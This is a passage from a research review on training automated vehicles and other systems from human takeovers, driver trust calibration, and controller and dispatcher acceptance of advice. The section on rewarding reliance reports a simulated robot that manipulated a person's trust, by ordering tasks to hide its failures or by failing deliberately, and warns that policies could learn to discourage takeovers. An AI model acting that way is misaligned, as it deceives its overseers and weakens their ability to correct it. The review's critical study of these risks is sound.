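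The evidence that DRARL can recognise harmless disengagements is weaker. DRARL correctly classed 92.5 percent of 2,400 casual examples, but these were frames from ordinary driving in which the researchers assumed a driver had taken over. For faults outside the policy, they placed rubbish on a simulated road and had a program stop the vehicle in place of a driver. DRARL recognised 94.7 percent of 600 such frames. Neither test used a real driver's reason for taking over. Real drivers are probably more likely to take over casually when something looks slightly odd, and those cases would be harder to separate from policy failures.

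### Replaying bus disengagements

Buses follow fixed routes, so their disengagements tend to cluster at the same difficult places, such as unprotected turns and narrow merges. In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected disengagements from automated buses in service on city routes. Their system logged a disengagement only when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving were followed by 20 consecutive frames of manual driving, which excludes brief touches of the controls.

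Yang and colleagues sorted these records by replaying them in a simulator with the original policy in control, and kept the 756 cases in which the policy consistently failed. The replays give an estimate of what the bus would have done if the driver had not stepped in, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulator models everyone else on the road.

For each case, a program creates a safe variant, for instance by moving the bus slightly, and an unsafe one, for instance by putting a slow vehicle in its path. The policy's network turns each scene into a list of numbers. Training makes the original scene's numbers more similar to the safe variant's than to the unsafe variant's by minimising

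−log [exp(s₁ / τ) / (exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ))].

Here s₁ is the similarity to the safe variant, s₂ is the similarity to the unsafe one, and τ controls how strongly the difference counts. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of rewards. With τ at 0.1, the loss is 0.69 if the similarities are equal and 0.13 if they are 0.9 and 0.7. The policy also learns to copy the drivers' corrections, and another term keeps it close to its previous version.

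The tests covered more than 2,500 past disengagements and used a combined score for safety, comfort and progress.

| Policy | Combined score | Collision avoidance | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 94.6 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 61.3 |
| Copying corrections only | 51.5 | 94.5 | 60.0 | 44.5 | 60.9 |
| DTCCL | 69.7 | 96.5 | 85.7 | 75.4 | 58.7 |

The paper claims a 48.6 percent improvement, but its own figures give 56 percent over the original policy and 35 percent over copying. The gain is substantial either way, and most of it came from keeping a safer time gap from other road users and making more progress.

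The original policy scored surprisingly high on collision avoidance in the simulator, given that a driver had taken over in every one of these situations. Perhaps most of the takeovers were precautions or responses to something milder than a coming crash. The simulated traffic may also have been easier to handle than real traffic.

Yang and colleagues describe a continuous cycle in which buses receive an updated policy and collect new disengagements, but the reported gains all come from their own simulator. They do not compare how often drivers took over on the road before and after an update, or say whether the test cases exclude the 756 used for training. They describe the process as running without human supervision, although each new case depends on a safety driver deciding to step in.

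### Takeovers as preference pairs

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) turns each takeover into a preference label that ranks the supervisor's action above the policy's most likely action.

The takeovers in DTCCL came from a simulated supervisor in CARLA, not from a person. Liu and colleagues used one because, they say, the lack of public takeover data has held back research. The supervisor had access to the exact position of every road user. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. The post-training survey by Yang and colleagues, a separate team, describes the data as coming from expert takeovers and disengagements, so a reader could easily mistake them for fleet records.

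The policy first copies the supervisor's corrections, as in DAgger, and then trains on the preference labels with a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy:

loss = −log σ(β × [log π(a_supervisor) − log π(a_policy)] − m) + log σ(−m).

β and the margin m are both 0.1. If the policy gives the supervisor's action a probability of 10 percent and its own choice 40 percent, the loss is about 0.08. The loss reaches zero once the policy ranks the supervisor's action first, so the policy stops changing in situations where it already acts as the supervisor would.

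| Training after initial imitation | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25% |
| Copying corrections, one round | 63.6 | 30% |
| Preference labels, one round | 63.4 | 33% |
| Both, one round | 65.9 | 35% |
| Both, four rounds | 71.4 | 41% |

These results come from Bench2Drive's 220 closed-loop routes. The preference labels helped beyond plain copying, although the differences after one round amount to only a few routes. Repeating the process with new takeovers helped more. The policy's average distance from the benchmark's recorded paths, which another driving program had produced, rose from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so the policy would have looked slightly worse in an open-loop test.

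A fifth round brought no clear improvement. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which can locate traffic lights but does not explicitly recognise their colour. A supervisor that can detect red lights can keep correcting such a policy, but the policy may still lack a reliable way to tell when to stop.

The car also tended to stay still after stopping, so Liu and colleagues added a rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. Before any training on takeovers, this addition raised the driving score from 56.3 to 61.8 but cut the rule-obeying factor from 0.77 to 0.67. The higher score therefore partly reflects the car getting further while breaking more rules.

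The simulated supervisor follows a fixed rule, so its takeovers lack the ambiguity of real ones. If a third of a fleet's takeovers were precautions or mandatory handovers at roadworks, about a third of the preference labels could train the policy to avoid acceptable actions. TakeAD would need a way to filter out such takeovers before training on fleet records.

### What fleet records can and cannot add

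Fleets encounter rare events that a short training session would probably miss. Zhou and colleagues had enough disengagements to reconstruct 100 cases of people rushing into the road, while one supervisor in a 50-minute session might not see any. But disengagements become rarer as the policy improves. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement in the United States. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 134 million kilometres to collect 2,843 disengagements. Privately owned cars could supply more takeovers, but their drivers aren't trained to supervise a policy.

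The records also contain little information about the supervising driver. DRARL and DTCCL use the movements of the vehicle and its surroundings, and DTCCL adds the driver's corrections. Neither uses data on how tired the driver was, how much they trusted the system, or what instructions the company had given them. Each record covers only a short period around a takeover, so if a driver misses or tolerates a fault, nothing goes into the training data.

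The studies also have no control group on the road. A bus operator could create one by installing the updated policy in half its buses, running both halves on the same routes, and not telling the safety drivers which version they had. If each half would normally have about 100 disengagements during the trial, a 30 percent drop in the updated half would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

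## Experiments on drivers' trust in automated vehicles

Fleet records show when a driver took over, but not how much the driver trusted the car. In an experiment, researchers can ask drivers about their trust. They can also choose when the car makes a mistake and see whether drivers leave it in control when it can handle the situation and take over when it can't.

### Measuring trust and reliance

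Most experiments measure trust with questionnaires. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) asked people working with a robot arm four questions, such as how far they could count on it to do its job, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The scale in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) is specific to automated driving and also covers risk and doing other tasks during the drive.

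A questionnaire at the end of a drive misses changes in trust during it. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) therefore paused their driving simulator at red lights and stop signs and asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 100. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), simulator participants reported their trust during the drive by pressing buttons on the steering wheel.

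Behaviour can also be a sign of trust. *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka, 2019) reports a simulator study of adaptive cruise control. Drivers who trusted the system completely tended to keep their feet far from the pedals and intervened late in dangerous situations. Researchers also record where drivers look, whether they take over, and whether they are willing to do something else, such as read. These signs are all ambiguous, since a driver who watches the road constantly may distrust the car or just be following instructions.

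*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at the roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean the driver has understood the scene or only that they did as the car asked. A driver can also be happy to leave the car in control but unable to take over.

A high average score doesn't mean that trust is well calibrated, because a score of 5 out of 7 on a questionnaire isn't tied to any particular level of system capability. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 938 people about facial recognition for policing and payments, and recommends aiming for moderate to high trust and treating complete trust as a possible warning sign. That is sensible, but even moderate trust would be too much for a system that fails half the time.

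A better test compares how often a driver relies on the car in situations it can handle and in situations it can't. In a hypothetical example, two drivers each face 100 situations, 80 of which the car can handle.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Left the car in control when it could cope | 72 of 80 (90%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Left the car in control when it could not cope | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
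| Left the car in control overall | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The difference would be 1 for a driver who always chose correctly, and 0 for one who always relied on the car, never relied on it, or decided by tossing a coin. Driver A can tell the two kinds of situation apart and driver B can't, although their average trust and total reliance are identical. However, the measure needs a fair number of failures. With only 20 failures, the margin of error on driver A's 20 percent is about 18 percentage points either way. If the car never fails, the difference can't be calculated because there is no second rate to subtract.

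### Failures and first impressions

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested how quickly people adjust to a system's reliability. They led 42 participants to start with either too much or too little trust, then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations. Each participant saw the system perform at 95, 80 and 70 percent accuracy. Reported trust quickly followed the accuracy in both groups, but the starting level of trust continued to affect participants' behaviour at the different accuracy levels. People may therefore say that a system has become less reliable and still act on their first impression of it, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

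Avetisyan and colleagues also studied first impressions, by varying what they told 70 people before showing them videos of real automated drives. They told one group that self-driving vehicles had 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. They told another that human error caused 94 percent of serious crashes, and gave a third group no information. Everyone then watched one drive without errors and one in which the car couldn't get through roadworks and remote staff gave it wrong guidance.

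| Information beforehand | Trust after the drive with errors | Trust after the drive without errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 5.18 |
| Emphasis on risks | 3.22 | 5.12 |
| Emphasis on safety | 3.49 | 5.35 |

The information had a large effect at first, explaining about 43 percent of the variation in trust before the drives. After the drives, the groups differed by less than 0.3 points, while errors lowered trust by about 1.8 points. With about 23 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. The main statistical model also adjusted for trust measured just after participants received the information, which would hide any effect that worked through that initial trust. However, the simple averages also suggest that the information had little lasting effect.

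Participants also rated 19 emotions. In the analysis, feelings of confidence accounted for 47 percent of the effect of errors on trust, anxiety for 18 percent and hostility for 11 percent. The figure for confidence is hard to interpret because participants rated it at the same time as trust, and the confidence score includes the words "confident" and "secure", which may be other ways of describing trust. Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that designers should foster positive emotions to help calibrate trust. That doesn't follow, because positive emotions would raise trust in an unreliable car as well as a reliable one.

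Physical signs of emotion were less clear. Heart rate was higher during the drive with errors, but skin conductance, which rises with sweating, showed no significant difference. Participants watched a screen on a desk and couldn't take over, so the experiment measured their trust but not their reliance.

Evidence conflicts on whether early or late failures damage trust more. Chen and colleagues cite robot experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. In Chen and colleagues' own data, however, a failure reduced trust more when trust was already high, which usually happens later. Both findings could be true if an early failure reduces trust less at first but trust then takes longer to recover. Chen and colleagues' model cannot represent this because it does not include when a failure happens. In the model, each success raises trust, so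 trust can recover after a failure, but it may recover differently after a car fails to detect a pedestrian than after a robot arm drops something.

### Telling people about limits and showing confidence

Advance information may work better if it describes a specific weakness. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people judged 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer. For every case, they saw the program's prediction, a score for its reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The introduction varied between participants. Some saw no examples, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the result a lot.

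Only the warning about altered images reliably affected calibration, and only in participants' ratings of individual predictions, not in the general trust questionnaire. If the result carries over to driving, telling people that a car may fail to detect lane markings in low sun would help more than telling them that it sometimes makes mistakes.

Calibration did not improve steadily over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because the researchers did not reveal the correct diagnoses. Drivers get more feedback, since they can usually see whether the car stays in its lane. The participants also found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which is a problem for any study that asks about both.

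Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied whether drivers can use a stated accuracy when they have to decide quickly. The car in their simulator suggested actions such as overtaking or avoiding another vehicle. If a suggestion is right with probability p, following it is worth

p × (gain if it is right) + (1 − p) × (gain if it is wrong).

Suppose a driver values successful overtaking at 2 and mistaken overtaking at −10. If suggestions to overtake are 80 percent accurate, following one is worth −0.4 on average, so it is better not to overtake. At 95 percent accuracy, following one is worth 1.4.

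With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers made close to optimal choices by this standard. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option whatever the car suggested. A confidence display is therefore of little use to a driver with two seconds to react. The standard is based on values that 315 people gave in a separate survey, so a choice can count as optimal and still lead to a crash.

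Displays can also make people feel better informed without helping them. Feng cites a study of takeover messages as a reminder that higher ratings need not mean better awareness of the traffic. Feng also describes a study in which passengers negotiated with a car through a language model. Ratings of the system were favourable, but some passengers tried to get around its refusal to speed. In a summary of earlier research, Ventura and colleagues note that AI explanations can increase trust without reliably improving decisions.

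In the invented example above, suppose a new display made driver A rely on the car in 95 percent of the situations it could handle and 25 percent of those it couldn't. Trust and total reliance would both rise, but the difference between the two rates would still be 0.70, and the driver would miss five failures instead of four.

### Predicting when a driver will switch off the automation

Jeevanandam and Jain tried to predict reliance from one second to the next. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city in which roadworks forced traffic into the left lane. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The model tracks each person's trust, perceived risk and workload, with a separate formula for each. For trust, it is

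T(next second) = a × T(now) + b × d + c,

where d is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The closer a is to 1, the more slowly trust changes. On average b was negative, meaning that roadworks lowered trust. The model predicts that the person will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

For example, suppose a driver has a = 0.98, b = −0.01 and c = 0.014, and their trust has settled at 0.7. In roadworks, their trust starts to fall towards 0.2. If their threshold is 0.5, and neither risk nor workload would keep the automation on, the model predicts that they will switch it off after 26 seconds.

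The model predicted whether the automation was on with more than 80 percent accuracy for 13 of the 16 people. For seven of them, it also closely matched the ratings of trust, risk and workload. Jeevanandam and Jain then fitted the model to the first half of each of these seven drives and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy ranged from 36 to 100 percent and exceeded 80 percent for four people. For one person, about five minutes of data were enough to predict all three later takeovers.

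These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because if someone leaves the automation on for 90 percent of a drive, a model that always predicts "on" will be 90 percent accurate. This seems to have happened with participant 2 in the fit to the whole drive. The model was 90 percent accurate, but its prediction never changed because none of the three states crossed its threshold.

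Jeevanandam and Jain suggest using such a model to decide how early to warn a driver, because someone whose trust is far above their threshold may need more time to take over. The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, although the participants didn't know that, so the results show when people stopped relying on a working car but not whether they would have taken over from a faulty one.

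### Systems that adjust to a person's trust

A car could also change its behaviour to calibrate the driver's trust. It can't observe trust directly, so researchers often treat this as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a method for planning when part of the state is hidden. The system keeps a probability for each possible level of trust, updates them based on what the driver does, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward.

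*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) models drivers who use hands-off partial automation at city intersections. The model estimates the driver's hidden state, trust and workload, from where they look and whether they rely on the automation. It also accounts for the automation's reliability and the complexity of the scene. The system uses the model to choose how much information to show the driver.

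An update might work as follows, with invented numbers. The system starts with a 50 percent probability that trust is high. A driver with high trust would take over at this intersection 10 percent of the time and one with low trust 60 percent of the time. If the driver takes over, the probability of high trust falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.14.

If the driver had also been watching the road closely, which is more common when trust is low, the probability of high trust would fall further. If the car can handle the intersection, the system might then show the pedestrians it has detected, or show less if the driver already seems overloaded. A warning would make more sense for a driver with high trust at an intersection the car handles badly.

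Akash and colleagues report that their model can use its running estimates of trust and workload to adjust the display appropriately. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) uses a similar design, in which the system infers trust from whether people follow its recommendations and workload from how long they take to respond. Both designs depend on the model interpreting its observations correctly. For example, a slow response could come from a heavy workload or from a driver carefully checking a recommendation they don't trust.

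Chen and colleagues tested their version in more detail, with a robot arm that cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. A successful move earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The penalty was 4 points for dropping the can and 9 for dropping the glass, and an intervention scored 0.

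The model assumes that people become more confident of success as their trust grows. If b is the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the glass, the probability that they let it try is

σ(3b − 9 × (1 − b)),

where σ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At b = 0.9 the probability is 86 percent, and at b = 0.6 it is 14 percent. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people. It described their choices slightly better than a model without trust, but that is weak support because it also had more parameters to adjust.

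The planner moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until last. The comparison robot ignored trust and started with the glass. In an online experiment with 201 people, the planner reduced interventions by 54 percent for the can and 31 percent for the glass. With a real robot and 20 people, nobody intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass fell by 71 percent. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the improvement came largely from the order of the tasks and could not have been detected by comparing trust scores alone.

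The robot never failed in either experiment, so people never needed to intervene and more reliance was always better. Chen and colleagues also simulated an unreliable robot that dropped the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it try to move the glass would lose 7.8 points on average. The planner had the robot reach for the can first to test how much the simulated person trusted it. If the person didn't intervene, the robot deliberately dropped the bottles to lower their trust before reaching for the glass.

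A car can hardly make deliberate mistakes in traffic. The robot arm's deliberate mistakes also mislead people about the bottles, which it can handle well. The planner has to use them because its model has only one trust value for all objects and the arm couldn't speak, whereas a car could warn the driver about the situation it can't handle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate trust values for different functions might be more accurate.

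*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models the person as a supervisor who may take over when trust is low. Trust in the model changes according to the incident, whether the robot handled it and whether the supervisor intervened. A similar model might help estimate how much approval to infer from steps in the training data where the supervisor did not intervene, if researchers first checked its trust estimates against real supervisors.

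### The risk of rewarding reliance

A system that can influence trust might learn to gain more trust than its performance justifies. This happened in another simulation, where Chen and colleagues rewarded the robot for trust instead of performance. The robot reached first for the glass, which it couldn't handle reliably, because the person was most likely to intervene at the start. If the person intervened, they wouldn't see the robot fail, so their trust would fall less. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised performance.

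Some of the training methods described earlier create a similar incentive. A learner that loses a point at each takeover scores best by discouraging takeovers. If it controls only the steering and pedals, it might learn to drive smoothly while ignoring hazards that the supervisor also tends to miss. If it also controls the display, it could learn to show whatever makes people least likely to take over. None of the driving studies above reports this behaviour, but most gave their systems no chance to develop it.

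One option is to reward the system for appropriate reliance, but if the reward only counts drivers' correct decisions, the system would encourage blind reliance. Suppose a car can handle 98 percent of situations. A driver who always relies on it is right 98 percent of the time. An attentive driver who relies on it in 95 percent of the situations it can handle, and in 10 percent of those it can't, is right only about 95 percent of the time.

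Failures need a larger penalty. If the system scores 1 when the driver relies on it and it succeeds, −w when the driver relies on it and it fails, and 0 when the driver takes over, the attentive driver produces a higher score than the blindly trusting one when w is above about 2.7. With w = 3, as for the wine glass, reliance raises the system's expected score only where its chance of success is above 75 percent, so the system is not rewarded for encouraging trust elsewhere.

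This scheme also scores every takeover 0, so nobody has to work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. But somebody still has to recognise the failures. If the car passes a cyclist far too closely and nothing happens, its log may record a success, particularly if the car never detected the cyclist. The system also has to estimate accurately how likely it is to cope. If it overestimates this on an icy road, a reward for appropriate reliance will lead it to encourage the driver to trust it there.

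### When the policy changes

None of these studies reports retraining the driving policy while participants were using it. Ayoub and colleagues came closest, since each of their participants experienced three levels of accuracy. But retraining can change where a car fails as well as how often. Suppose an update fixes all 20 situations that the car in the invented example couldn't handle, but creates 20 new failures in situations where driver A had learned to rely on it. The car is as reliable as before, but if driver A doesn't change her habits, she will now rely on it in 70 percent of the situations it can handle and in all of those it can't. The difference between these two rates falls from 0.70 to −0.30.

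A software update can change a car overnight, and it is unknown how fast a driver would adapt. In the experiment by Jeevanandam and Jain, trust tended to change more slowly than perceived risk or workload. Trust may also develop differently from one session to the next. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a Purdue University thesis, found different trust dynamics in participants' two simulator sessions, held a week apart, but suggests that a single model may be able to capture both.

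Benk and Sokol point out that trust calibration requires a stable reference point. They are concerned with systems that change their users' goals, but retraining a system changes the reference point more directly. Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot's abilities stayed the same, but note that a planner could track changes in those abilities as part of its state. Feng calls for long-term studies that include changes in a car's driving ability.

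For now, the results above apply to systems that stay the same while people get to know them. But while a supervisor is training a policy, it may improve or get worse within minutes. The takeover experiments described earlier exposed people to changing policies but did not measure their trust against what the policy could do at that moment. Researchers could do both by switching some participants to a different version halfway through a session and telling only half of them about the change. The most useful measurements would come from situations that one version handles and the other does not.

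## Studies with air traffic controllers, railway dispatchers and pilots

Air traffic controllers and railway dispatchers are trained professionals who direct many vehicles from a distance and are responsible for all of them, whereas a driver supervises one car and is usually an amateur. Automation for controllers and dispatchers often proposes an action that they can accept or reject. Each response could serve as a training label for a policy, so it matters why they accept or reject a proposal.

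### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Controllers have to keep aircraft apart. In the airspace between airports, two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The controller can turn or slow either one, so a conflict usually has several safe solutions. Programs that calculate the best solution have existed for decades, but controllers have often rejected these programs, partly because they would have solved the conflict differently themselves.

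*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral thesis based on work with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, examined whether controllers would accept a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. Because no such machine existed, the team simulated one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. Three weeks later they worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half the time the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and otherwise it was a colleague's solution that also worked but involved a different aircraft, type of instruction or direction of turn. The team had rotated the traffic and renamed the exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

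| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

Controllers were clearly more willing to accept advice in their own style, but they still rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page about the follow-up research, gives 61 rejections, which barely changes the rate. The total amount of advice is slightly puzzling, because 16 controllers with 16 scenarios each would have received 256 pieces, half of them replays, but the thesis gives 512. The higher figure would fit if each controller went through the set twice, once under each of two rules about what happened when they did not respond. Under one rule the advice lapsed after 15 seconds, and under the other the system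 carried it out. The rule made no detectable difference, because controllers nearly always answered in time.

Acceptance varied with the amount of traffic about as much as with the style of the advice. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they evaluated advice less thoroughly under time pressure. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, so workload may not explain the whole gap. If workload explains most of the gap, a system trained to maximise acceptance could gain as much by waiting until the controller is busy as by learning the controller's style.

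All the suggestions were safe, and the team told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict. The experiment therefore measured the controllers' willingness to accept sound advice, and could not show whether they would be more likely to miss a dangerous suggestion if it resembled their own work.

### Inconsistency, distrust of machines, or the display

A controller might reject a solution they once preferred because their preference has changed, because they distrust machines, or because the display doesn't make the reason for the solution clear. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of whom were trainees, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

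The evidence for inconsistency is the strongest. Each controller solved the same disguised conflict four times. Only six always chose the same aircraft to move, and only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. The controllers looked more consistent when the researchers looked at whether the moved aircraft went behind or in front of the other. Seven favoured going behind, four favoured going in front, and three did each twice. Westin's thesis, which pooled data from several experiments, also found that controllers were consistent in broad strategy but not in details such as exact heading.

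The researchers tested for distrust of machines by telling five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and more like their own solutions, although the suggested solutions were identical. Some participants also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

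The nine trainees tested two displays, one of which gave more information about the surrounding traffic. They found the more detailed display easier to understand but accepted the same share of advice with both. They accepted 78 percent of advice that matched their own style and 67 percent of other advice, a difference of only two decisions out of 18. The experiment is too small to rule out either distrust or the display as a cause of the rejections at Shannon.

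### What this means for learning one person's preferences

A Shannon controller who responded as in the experiment would reject a quarter of the advice from a policy that had learned to copy them perfectly. A training method that counted each rejection as a fault would then penalise the policy for safe actions that the controller had recently chosen.

More data can average out some of this inconsistency, but controllers produce data slowly. If a controller accepts their own type of solution 75 percent of the time and an alternative 57 percent of the time, telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 100 responses to each type. At one conflict every two minutes, the controller would have to work for almost seven hours to establish a single preference. In the driving simulators described earlier, a supervised car generated 10,000 steps in 12 minutes, although neighbouring steps were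 very similar.

With broader labels, a policy could learn that a controller prefers to turn one aircraft behind another, then use a safety rule to choose the exact heading. It would learn the fairly stable part of the controller's behaviour and not accidental differences of a few degrees.

Personalised advice also has drawbacks when people work in shifts. The next controller has to understand what the last one was doing, which is harder if their advisers have different styles. Westin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that copying a controller will sometimes reproduce human errors. They still suggest introducing automation with advice in the controller's own style, then moving towards better solutions as trust grows. That might make a good system easier to introduce, but controllers would at first trust it because its advice resembled their own decisions, and they could trust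 a bad system for the same reason.

### Controllers judge a learned policy

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a later experiment that included advice from reinforcement learning. The participants were 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The Italian group had an average of 21 years' experience and the Swedish group 17, compared with 2.5 years at Shannon.

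Each controller first solved six conflict scenarios six times each, for a total of 36 conflicts. The team wanted to train a neural network on each controller's solutions but had too little data, so they built the personal advisers from patterns in each controller's choices. They had enough data to train a network on the whole group's solutions. The third adviser, a reinforcement learning program, used none of the controllers' solutions. It adjusted an existing conflict-avoidance method that treats other aircraft as repelling the controlled aircraft and the destination as attracting it. The program learned how far ahead to act and how much separation to aim for, to avoid conflicts while keeping detours short.

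The controllers then judged advice from all three in two scenarios.

| Simulation | Separation the learned policy aimed for | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Learned policy |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No clear overall difference |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and learned policy |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

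In Italy the learned policy gave its advice about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden it gave advice at 96 seconds or later and aimed for a much wider gap. Westin and colleagues think these differences help explain the mixed results. The two countries are also hard to compare because the Swedish controllers could reject advice outright, while the Italians could only modify it. Still, professionals can evidently prefer a policy that has learned nothing from them if it acts early and makes small changes. The paper's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable is too general, because the result from Italian scenario A suggests the opposite.

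The experiment also varied how much the display explained. The simplest version showed only the proposed heading, while the fullest added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and a sentence stating the intended separation. More explanation did not raise acceptance overall. In Italian scenario B, when the advice was fully explained, controllers who normally left a similar gap changed the proposed separation by a median of zero, while those with different habits changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles. The explanation seems to have helped people notice that they disagreed. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should aim for understanding, even when this lowers acceptance.

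### Rescheduling trains in Flatland

When a train breaks down, a dispatcher may have to hold, reroute or cancel other trains within minutes. On a busy network, a local decision can cause delays far away. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and Laurent, 2020) introduced a simplified simulator for this task, developed with the Swiss Federal Railways, whose network carries more than 10,000 train runs a day.

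Flatland represents the railway as a grid. At each time step a train can go forward, turn left or right where the track allows, stop, or continue as before. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the run. Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, describe a contest in which trains also broke down at random for 20 to 50 steps. Each train lost a point for every step before it reached its destination. The contest score was

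1 − (average number of steps before arrival) / (time limit).

With a limit of 560 steps, a train that arrives after 140 steps contributes 0.75 to the average, while one that never arrives contributes 0. Many teams using learning methods added their own rewards because this reward gave little guidance during the journey. If the penalties for trouble on the track were too strict, trains could learn never to enter the network, just as a badly chosen reward could keep a car parked.

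The best entries used conventional planning methods from operations research. The leading reinforcement learning teams all limited how many trains were on the network at once. Learned policies therefore had difficulty even on a simple grid with clear rules, mainly because one poor decision could block other trains.

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trace part of the difficulty to an imbalance in the training data. A train enters the network once but makes routing decisions throughout its journey, so a single policy gets little practice at deciding when to depart. They trained one policy to release trains and another to route them. In tests with 7 to 80 trains, nearly twice as many trains arrived as with rule-based methods or single-policy learning, and fewer than 5 percent got permanently stuck. All trains exchanged information without errors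 and ran at the same speed, so the tests provide little evidence about mixed traffic with slow freight trains.

No dispatcher took part in this training. The policies learned to delay or cancel trains in heavy congestion, mainly to get as many of the remaining trains as possible to their destinations. A dispatcher might prefer to cancel a half-empty midday train and keep the last train of the night running, even if fewer trains arrived in total. Dispatchers could teach a policy such priorities by providing preference labels for recorded disruptions after their shift.

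### Joint decisions by dispatchers and learned policies

The rail studies above do not settle what the dispatcher would do once a policy worked well. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, set out a research agenda for railways, air traffic and power grids. For railways, they describe two arrangements. In one, the system reschedules trains by itself while a supervisor reviews its performance and adjusts its priorities. In the other, the dispatcher and the system both propose solutions and check each other's.

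Mussi and colleagues warn against leaving people to watch passively, because attention drops quickly and unused skills fade. They suggest that the person act as a director who sets goals for one or more learned policies. A dispatcher could, for example, tell the system to relieve a crowded area by using secondary routes, and the system would work out which trains to move. This gives the person a reason to stay involved but makes errors harder to trace, because a bad result may come from either the instruction or the way the policy carried it out.

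They also want people and policies to keep learning from each other. The policy would adapt to the dispatcher's feedback while the dispatcher learned what the policy could do. But each policy update could make the dispatcher's knowledge out of date, as described in the previous section. The article is an agenda and doesn't test whether either arrangement works. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence on how more transparent systems affect workload and response times.

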